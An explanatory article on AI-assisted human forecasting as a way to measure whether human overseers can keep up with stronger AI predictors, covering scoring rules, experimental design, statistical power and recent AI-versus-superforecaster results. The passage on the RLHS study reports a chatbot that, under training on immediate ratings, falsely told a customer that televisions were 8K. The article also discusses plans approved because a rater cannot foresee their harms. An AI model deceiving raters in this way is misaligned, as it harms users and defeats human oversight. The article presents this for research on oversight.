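# AI-assisted human forecasters as a test of whether a weaker judge can keep up with a stronger predictor

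## Why forecasting can test whether people keep up with an AI

AI-assisted forecasting means consulting an AI system before estimating how likely a future event is or how large a future quantity will be. People mostly do this to get better predictions, but it also bears on a problem in AI safety. Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate what the system does and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. When people rate a plan of action, their rating can only be as good as their prediction of what the plan will lead to, and the AI may be better at predicting that than they are.

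Suppose an AI proposes that a supermarket chain close its four regional warehouses and supply every shop from one large automated site. A manager has to approve or reject the plan. The AI forecasts a 35% chance of a strike at the new site within a year, and it expects several small suppliers to drop out because they cannot deliver that far. The manager sees the savings but foresees neither problem. She approves the plan and rates it highly, which makes similar plans more likely in future. This can happen without the AI lying, if the proposal omits these forecasts and she does not ask about them.

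The manager is the *judge*, the person who must make a forecast or an evaluation. The *predictor* is the AI system that forecasts more accurately than she does, and the *prediction gap* is the difference in accuracy between them. The *assistant* is the language model the judge consults, which may be the predictor itself, explaining its forecasts, or a separate model. The question is whether an assistant's help lets the judge forecast nearly as well as the predictor. So far the evidence comes from one large randomised trial and a few smaller or indirect studies.

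### What the gap does to a rating

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop to show how training can go wrong when the rater has to guess at outcomes. A chatbot could see all the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played both customer and rater. When the rater scored each conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training, but the customer's real benefit fell below 0, the score for buying nothing. Buying something unsuitable scored −1. One chatbot learned to tell a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the televisions on offer were 8K, when none were. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before scoring, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

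Liang and colleagues' explanation depends on foresight. An immediate rating reflects the value the rater expects, which the chatbot can inflate by what it tells her, whereas a rating in hindsight is based on what happened. The experiment is a simplified version of the manager's problem, because the chatbot's advantage came from a product table hidden from the rater rather than from better reasoning about the future. In both cases, though, a wrong expectation leads to an inaccurate rating in the same way.

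Waiting for outcomes is often not an option. The warehouse plan would take years to play out and would be expensive to reverse. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead has an overseer reward each step according to how useful she expects it to be later, without letting the AI learn from the eventual result. This removes the AI's incentive to develop harmful multi-step plans that the overseer would not have understood, but it also keeps the AI from learning good plans that she would not have understood. The paper's example is Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. No human overseer could have predicted its value. A prediction gap can therefore lead the judge both to approve bad plans and to turn down good ones.

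### Questions that nobody can look up

To measure the gap, researchers need a task on which they can eventually find out who was right, such as forecasting. For example, a person alone, an AI alone and a person with an AI assistant can all predict today whether the central bank will raise its interest rate before 1 March. On that date, researchers can score all three predictions against the same outcome.

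Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) chose forecasting for *AI-Augmented Predictions* because the forecasters, the AI and the experimenters all cannot know the answer when the question is asked. By contrast, when non-experts answer hard questions with AI help in an experiment, somebody already has the answer key, and the answers may have been in the model's training data.

Memorisation is a serious worry with questions about the past. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard as asking a forecaster unresolved questions, waiting, and then scoring the answers. Because the wait can last months or years, many researchers instead run a back-test, in which they restrict the system to information from before some past date and ask about what has happened since. Answers can leak into back-tests in several ways. The question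 "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was written in 2021 and used in a test in 2025. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can work out that the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search engines can also reveal later information. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, an association that dates from the events of January 2021. Models' official knowledge cutoffs are unreliable too. OpenAI's documentation listed October 2023 for GPT-4o, but after a prompt that moved the date to November, the model named the day on which Presidents Biden and Xi met that month, though it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October.

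Later work has confirmed this concern and tried to address it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that modern models reading central-bank texts recall economic outcomes that a reader without such memory could not know, though there was too little data to show whether this improved their forecasts. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that blocks web pages that date from after the cutoff or reveal the answer.

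Leakage would be especially damaging in a test of assistance. A predictor that had memorized the answer would seem much better at forecasting than the judge, and an assistant that had memorized it could simply give it to the judge. The experiment would then show a large gap that assistance almost closes, but neither result would reflect forecasting ability.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the score for one question is (p − y)². A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful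 baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A person who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% would raise her expected score to 0.20, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Honesty gives her the best average score she can expect, but as Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who cares only about finishing first may do better by gambling.

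A Brier score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, for example, a crowd is well calibrated if about 20% of the outcomes to which it gives a probability of 0.20 occur. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration on this small set is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful. Her Brier score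 is also slightly better (lower), at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the uniform forecaster.

*How to measure metacognition* breaks the Brier score into the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus a resolution term that grows as the forecasts better separate more likely events from less likely ones. So an assistant could improve a judge's score just by talking her out of overconfidence, without telling her anything about the specific case. The supermarket manager would gain little from that, because she needs to know that this plan, unlike most, carries a serious risk of a strike.

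### Base rates and good forecasters

The base rate of an event is how often events of its kind happen. Forecasters who ignore it, an error known as base-rate neglect, can do worse than people who know only the base rate. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) found this error in experts' forecasts for their own trials. The researchers asked the lead investigators of newly registered trials for the probability of a statistically significant main result, of full recruitment and of completion on time, then waited for the outcomes. The last column of the table gives the chance that a trial that succeeded had a higher forecast than one that failed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

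| Event | Average forecast | Actually happened | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant main result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Completion on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

When predicting a trial's main result, the investigators scored no better than if they had answered 50% every time, though they could to some extent tell the promising trials from the others. They had almost no ability to tell which trials would finish on time. Giving every trial a 27.3% chance, the rate at which comparable trials finish on time, would have scored 0.14, which is better than the investigators' 0.52. Only 740 of the 4,443 investigators approached sent forecasts, and people with a stake in a plan may be more hopeful than an outside judge. Still, the investigators' expertise in a plan's subject did not make them good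 at predicting how the plan would turn out.

Base rates are harder to find for one-off events. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) note in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that an analyst forecasting how the Syrian civil war will affect Syria's neighbours can compare it with only a few other, rather different wars.

Base rates also affect what counts as a good score. Someone who always states the correct base rate b can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. A score of 0.10 might be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so the judge, the predictor and the assisted judge must all answer the same questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster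 who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the even-odds questions averages 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but improves moderately on the even-odds questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10, which looks better. This matters for oversight because the side effects that ought to stop a plan are often rare and severe, and the average prediction gap could be small even when the gap on those questions is large.

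The human benchmark in forecasting is the superforecaster, a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a contest that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) put the top 2% of their first-year forecasters, 60 people, in five elite teams for the second year. These teams beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if their earlier success had been luck. On questions open for at least a month, their first-week forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone (lower is better). These scores use an older scale that runs from 0 to 2; on a scale from 0 to 1, they are about 0.13 and 0.23. Working in strong teams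 accounts for some of the difference. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, superforecasters' accuracy lasted across hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics. The best AI forecasters had come close to superforecasters by July 2026, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That would put them well ahead of most of the people who might have to judge an AI's plans.

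Some questions ask for a quantity instead of a probability. Schoenegger and colleagues asked how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023, and what a dollar would cost in rubles at the end of that month. Such forecasts are scored by absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the true value. A forecast of 20,000 arrivals when 23,000 people come is off by 3,000. Because an error of 3,000 people can't be meaningfully averaged with an error of three rubles, Schoenegger and colleagues divided the errors on each question by the standard deviation in the control group, the participants without forecasting help. Absolute error doesn't measure calibration, because a person who is sure of 20,000 gets the same score as a person who is guessing 20,000.

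### From forecasting an event to judging an action

To approve a plan, the manager has to compare its likely results with what would happen otherwise. Here that means comparing the chain with one large site to the chain with its four old warehouses. Only one of those futures will occur, so the forecast for the other can never be scored. Mellers and colleagues note that the evidence in policy debates often consists of conjecture about what would have happened under a different choice.

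Conditional questions help only in part. "If the chain builds the single site, will there be a strike within a year?" can be scored only if the chain builds it. Even then, companies that choose such a plan may already be in trouble with their workers, so a good forecaster will give a high probability that partly reflects the company and not the plan. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the same objection to conditional prediction markets, arguing that no wording of the rules for settling the bet captures the causal claim that people usually have in mind. The plan's effect may also be small compared with the error in the forecasts. A judge might forecast profits of £52 million with the plan and £50 million without it, each give or take £10 million. Both could be respectable forecasts, but unless their errors largely cancel, she could learn very little from the difference between them.

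Some decisions also depend on values. Two managers who agree on every probability can disagree about how many lost suppliers a given saving is worth, and no later event will show which of them was right. Even an assistant that closed the prediction gap completely would not settle their disagreement.

Forecasting tests also make the judge's task easier by giving her the question. The manager had not thought about strikes at all, which is a different problem from putting the risk of one at 5% when it should have been 35%. When researchers ask her for the probability of a strike, they have already done part of the predictor's work for her by raising the possibility.

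## How to measure whether assistance closes the gap

A test of assistance has to compare the assisted judge with more than the same judge working without assistance. A full test has five arms, each a different way of answering the same forecasting questions. The table gives an invented Brier score for each arm (lower is better).

| Arm | Invented score | What researchers cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
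| Person alone | 0.20 | Whether the assistant helped at all |
| AI alone | 0.12 | How large the prediction gap was, and whether the assisted person did worse than the AI |
| Person with AI | 0.15 | What people do with the help |
| Mechanical combination (here, the average of the two forecasts) | 0.15 | Whether people used the advice better than a fixed formula would |
| Person with a deliberately bad AI | 0.25 | Whether people were judging the advice or just following it |

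The people working alone should be a separate, randomly chosen group with the same questions, time and pay as the assisted group. If the same people forecast first alone and then with the assistant, the second look at each question may help them even if the assistant is useless. Giving the comparison group a different tool also changes what the test measures. Schoenegger and colleagues gave theirs a weaker model instructed not to forecast, so their trial has no group working alone.

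The AI-alone arm has to use the predictor. If the assistant is a separate, weaker model, its score does not measure how far the judge is behind the system she oversees.

Researchers often leave out the mechanical combination, in which a fixed rule combines the AI's judgments with those of unassisted people, but it can account for much of an apparent success. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict unless its confidence was 62% or lower, in which case they used the majority verdict of several people who had worked without help. This rule was right 89.3% of the time, because on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time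 and the AI 60.5%. When the people checking those sentences could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. So the rule alone accounted for 1.6 points of the 3.6-point gain over the AI. The rule's accuracy may be slightly overstated, since the researchers picked a threshold that worked well on the same sentences.

Such rules do not always help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried 260 set-ups for choosing between a human and an AI answer. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two sources. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a further obstacle in forecasting, where people's errors and models' errors tend to go in the same direction.

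### The share of the gap closed

The first three arms give a single measure of how far assistance brings the judge towards the predictor:

share closed = (error of person alone − error of assisted person) / (error of person alone − error of AI alone)

With the invented scores, the share is (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.20 − 0.12) = 0.05 / 0.08, or 62.5%. A share of 0% means the assistant made no difference, and 100% means the assisted person forecast as well as the AI. If her score with the assistant were 0.22, the share would be −25%, because the help made her forecasts worse. If it were 0.10, the share would be 125%, and she would have beaten the AI, which she could do only by adding something of her own.

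The formula makes sense only if the AI is clearly the better forecaster. When the two are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, and tiny changes in the scores produce enormous shares. When the person is better, the denominator is negative, so an improvement gives a negative share. The share also doesn't show how large the remaining gap is. Closing 62.5% of a gap of 0.08 leaves 0.03, while closing 62.5% of a gap of 0.24 leaves 0.09, which is larger than the entire first gap. Researchers should therefore report the scores as well as the share.

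AI safety researchers were already using a similar formula. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a large model on the small model's labels, which contained mistakes, and compared it with the small model and with a large model trained on the correct answers. Their measure, "performance gap recovered", is the large model's improvement over its weak supervisor divided by the improvement that correct answers would have given. A version of GPT-4 trained by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses the measure. The arithmetic is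 the same, but Burns and colleagues measured how well the strong model did despite its weak supervisor, whereas a test of assistance measures how much the weaker party, the judge, improves.

### Copying closes the whole gap

The easiest way for a judge to close the gap is to copy the AI's forecast on every question. The judge then scores 0.12, the same as the AI, and closes 100% of the gap without checking anything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater who receives the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

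Copying the AI's forecast does no harm as long as the AI is accurate and honest. The supermarket manager who copies a 35% forecast of a strike is better informed than before. But if the AI reports 3% instead, she will copy that too and approve the plan. Her rating then adds nothing to what the AI reported about its own plan. An experiment with an honest assistant cannot reveal this weakness, because copying is the best strategy for most people there.

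Partial copying is harder to spot. The weight of advice is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she copies it. Suppose a judge gives the AI's forecast the same weight w on every question, whatever the question is about and however good the AI's reasons are. If D is the average squared difference between her own forecasts and the AI's, a little algebra gives

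share closed = w + w(1 − w) × D / (error of person alone − error of AI alone)

The last term is never negative when the AI is the better forecaster, so a forecaster who always moves halfway towards the AI closes at least half the gap. Anything above half comes from errors in opposite directions partly cancelling. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) makes the same point about groups, whose average forecast scores better than their members do on average. If her forecasts and the AI's typically differ by 20 percentage points, D is 0.04, and moving halfway closes 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.04 / 0.08 = 62.5% of the gap, exactly the share in the invented case. The mechanical average in the table also scores 0.15, so nothing in the first four arms suggests that these people did more than average their own forecasts with the AI's.

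The arm with the bad assistant can distinguish people who examine the assistant's reasons from people who average its forecasts with their own, even if both groups score the same with a good assistant. Researchers give a separate group an assistant that looks the same but has instructions to forecast badly, and do not tell them about the change. Suppose this assistant scores 0.36 by itself. People who average its forecasts with their own might score 0.25, as in the table, which is much worse than the 0.20 they would have scored alone. People who examine its reasons and reject the poor ones would stay close to 0.20.

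The bad assistant's errors have to be plausible. If it predicts that ten million migrants will cross the Mediterranean in a month, people will reject the figure, and the experiment will show only that they can recognise an absurd number. A harder and more realistic version would mix a few bad forecasts into mostly good advice, since an assistant that is always bad gives people many chances to notice.

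For questions with right and wrong answers, researchers can get some of the same information without a bad assistant by looking separately at the questions that the AI got wrong. Shi and colleagues did this with tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time without assistance and 61.7% of the time when an AI showed them up to three candidate answers with reasons. The assisted groups were much less likely to catch an error. On the questions that the AI got wrong when it answered by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the questions it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which nearly cancelled the fall in the overall score. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the changes.

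This method works less well for forecasts. An AI that gives an event a 70% chance isn't necessarily wrong if the event doesn't happen. If its forecasts are well calibrated, three in ten such events will not happen, and on those questions everyone who sensibly followed the advice will seem to have relied on it too much. With a deliberately bad assistant, researchers know the advice is poor before anyone knows the outcome, and they choose at random who receives it.

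### How many questions a test needs

Even a well-designed test can fail because outcomes depend partly on luck. If one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 40%, the first will score better if the event happens, even if 40% was the more accurate probability. Averaging out this luck requires many questions.

Suppose the difference between two arms' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, which is plausible when the forecasts typically differ by about 20 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference, which measures how far it is likely to be off by chance, is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of questions. This is about 0.037 with 30 questions and 0.02 with 100. An observed gap of 0.08 on 30 questions would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.15. That interval barely excludes zero, and the true gap could plausibly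 be very small or nearly twice the observed gap.

The next table shows the chance that a test with the usual 5% false-positive rate would detect each difference in the invented case. The last column uses the conventional target of an 80% chance of detection, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also uses in its advice on how many questions to include in tests of language models.

| Comparison | True difference | Chance of detection, 30 questions | Chance of detection, 100 questions | Questions needed for an 80% chance |
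|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone and AI alone | 0.08 | 59% | 98% | about 50 |
| Person alone and assisted person | 0.05 | 28% | 71% | about 125 |
| Assisted person and AI alone | 0.03 | 13% | 32% | about 350 |

A test with 100 questions would therefore probably show that the assistant helps, but probably not that the assisted person is still behind the AI. A result of "no significant difference" between the assisted person and the AI would reflect the small number of questions more than the success of the assistance.

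The share of the gap closed is even noisier, because both the top and the bottom of the fraction are uncertain. If the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 for all three pairs of arms, a measured share of 62.5% has a 95% interval from about 17% to 116% with 100 questions. With 30 questions, the interval runs from about −70% to almost 300%, so assistance could have seriously harmed the judge or made the judge far better than the AI.

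*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports similar results from a simulation that compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probabilities, with others whose forecasts contained random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test found a significant difference less than half the time. Over 50 questions, a forecaster with moderate errors beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. The simulated questions were independent, but real questions are often related. Ten questions about one war may all depend on whether a ceasefire holds, so they provide much less information than ten questions about unrelated matters.

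Recruiting more people does not solve this problem. With enough participants, a study can measure very precisely how well they did on its questions and still reveal little about how they would do on others. Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 participants, but all of them answered the same six questions, so one surprising outcome could affect the whole study. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) drew on a pool of 30 questions, and each team answered ten.

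### Better than the person, or better than both

"AI assistance improves forecasting" can mean that assisted people beat unaided people, or that they beat both unaided people and the AI alone. Researchers call the first result augmentation and the second synergy. The invented case shows augmentation but not synergy, because assisted people score 0.15, which is better than the 0.20 of unaided people but worse than the 0.12 of the AI alone.

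The most widely cited evidence on the difference is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. To compare different tasks, the paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, assisted people did better than unaided people (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, a small effect).

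The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. When the people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, which is the case that matters for a judge with a stronger predictor, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but better than the unaided people (g = 0.74). The last two figures would put assisted people a little more than halfway from their unaided level to the AI's, though this is only a rough estimate because the two averages may rest on different standard deviations.

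One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows both patterns with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Assistance closed 78% of the gap, but the AI alone was still more accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The formula for the share of the gap closed would give about −112% for this second task, despite the improvement, because people were already more accurate than the AI and there was no gap to close. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

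Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each yes-or-no decision by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. If the final decision differs from the AI's only when the person disagreed with it at first, the combination beats the AI only if people correct its mistakes more often than they overrule its right answers. For example, if the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100 and the judge corrects 5 of its 20 mistakes but overrules 8 of its right answers, the final score is 77. A judge who always copies the AI can only match its score, because she never overrules it.

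The type of task also made a difference. In decision tasks, where people chose between a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it did better on average (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results Vaccaro and colleagues could not rule out a true average of zero. The difference between the two types was statistically significant. Forecasting is closer to the decision tasks, because the person and the AI each answer the same question in full, and the person then chooses between the answers or settles on something in between.

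Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the most recent ones, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall effect in either direction when taken alone. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since examined generative AI separately in *AutoAnalysis*. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and again found that assisted people beat unaided people (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of person and AI (g = −0.35). Excluding experiments with unusually extreme results reduced the shortfall to −0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. An agent built on a different company's model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors.

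Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis measured how the AI performed alone. The other 397 can show that assistance helped people, but not whether there was a gap or how much of it the assistance closed.

An assisted judge can succeed at oversight even if she forecasts less accurately than the AI, as long as she comes close and can still notice when its advice is bad. A company needs her when it cannot yet trust the AI to decide. If it could, it would have little reason to accept a less accurate human decision, and the right standard would be synergy, meaning that the human and AI together outperform either alone.

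## How far AI forecasts are ahead of people's

In a 2023 forecasting tournament, OpenAI's GPT-4 was less accurate than the human crowd. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that the best models roughly matched the median forecast of people with little or no experience. They were still clearly behind superforecasters, even when they could read the news and see a human crowd's forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) also found that models were behind the top forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, though perhaps as good as the average user of such a site. AI systems have since overtaken the public and roughly matched the best human forecasters, so the size of the prediction gap now depends mostly on who the judge is.

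### ForecastBench

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing comparison of AI and human forecasts. Every two weeks the institute puts 500 yes-or-no questions to AI systems. Software generates half of them, the *dataset questions*, from public records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. One asked whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later. The other half, the *market questions*, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asks whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the final score.

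The human standard is the median forecast on each question from a group of superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The median is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster because individual errors partly cancel. Newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the institute corrects each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. It measures the difficulty of market questions by how far the market price was from the outcome, and estimates the difficulty of dataset questions from the scores of everyone who answered them.

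In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 0.131 on this adjusted scale, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). The public's median forecast ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when only the superforecasters were ahead of it.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters too. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. The institute tested whether luck could explain the difference between each system's score and the superforecasters'. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur 41%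 of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, all above the usual threshold of 0.05.

These tests could easily miss a small gap. The superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 was 0.02. If the standard deviation across questions is 0.2, as in the invented case, a test needs about 780 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counts only 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions behind the superforecasters' score, and the current AI systems answered none of them.

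The institute warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time. It also notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the success of elite teams in the earlier IARPA tournament supports its point. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it adds that AI developers get many attempts against a single human round. With hundreds of systems competing, the top system's rank probably reflects luck as well as skill.

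The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which could settle some of this, but no results had appeared by early December.

### The market price in the prompt

On the leaderboard behind the July announcement, forecasters could see a recent market price for each market question. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar corresponds roughly to a 36% chance, so a system can do well by repeating the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did this almost exactly. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the price unchanged.

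Dominus, a pseudonymous author working from the benchmark's public data, compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. The price in the prompt was ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077, so a system could improve on the price it received and still lose. This makes the test harsher than Dominus implies by describing the comparison price as the one forecasters "were shown". Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

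The leaderboard now uses a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster, on market questions | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| The institute's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some cited them in their reasoning. When tested individually, without the correction, the superforecasters (p = 0.017) and Cassi (p = 0.004) both beat even the due-date price. Dominus defends these two tests by saying that others had already singled out both forecasters. That is a good defense for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on largely the same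 data.

Good Judgment describes a similar result from the *Financial Times*, which back-tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system matched the market, and it cited market-based trackers as a main source in its explanations. Skilled people can sometimes do better than a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, and that they stayed ahead whichever way the one undecided race went. But the races were related and all took place on a single night, and the comparison did not include an AI.

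Betting markets don't cover private questions, such as whether a supermarket's plan for its warehouses will work. This matters for oversight because an AI system that owes much of its accuracy on public questions to market prices could have a smaller lead over the supermarket's manager on a private one.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus avoids the outdated human baseline by giving people and bots the same new questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions from a larger tournament for bots, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose the professionals for their records on the site. It then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the tournament's other questions, so no bot could be picked for luck on the 99. On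 yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which meets Good Judgment's objection about people working alone. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

score = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and p is the probability that the professionals gave to it. A negative score means that the professionals did better. If an event happens after the professionals gave it 80% and the bots gave it 65.5%, the score is about −20. If the bots gave it 79.8%, the score is about −0.25.

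*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for the six comparisons so far. The last interval in the table is an estimate based on the published p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
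| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Until mid-2025 the bots showed no sign of catching up with the professionals, but most of the gap then closed in less than a year. The summer result is close to a tie, though either side could really be ahead. At the bottom of the interval, for an event that happened, the bots would typically have given a probability of about 75% where the professionals gave 80%.

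In spring, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by larger margins. In summer, four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot. The choice of AI also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the same professionals.

Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions a season. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had won it for the first time. A few weeks earlier, while the summer contest was still under way, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he likens such results to exhibition matches and does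 not think they prove that AI systems equal the best people. Winning takes luck because the contest has so few questions and so many entrants.

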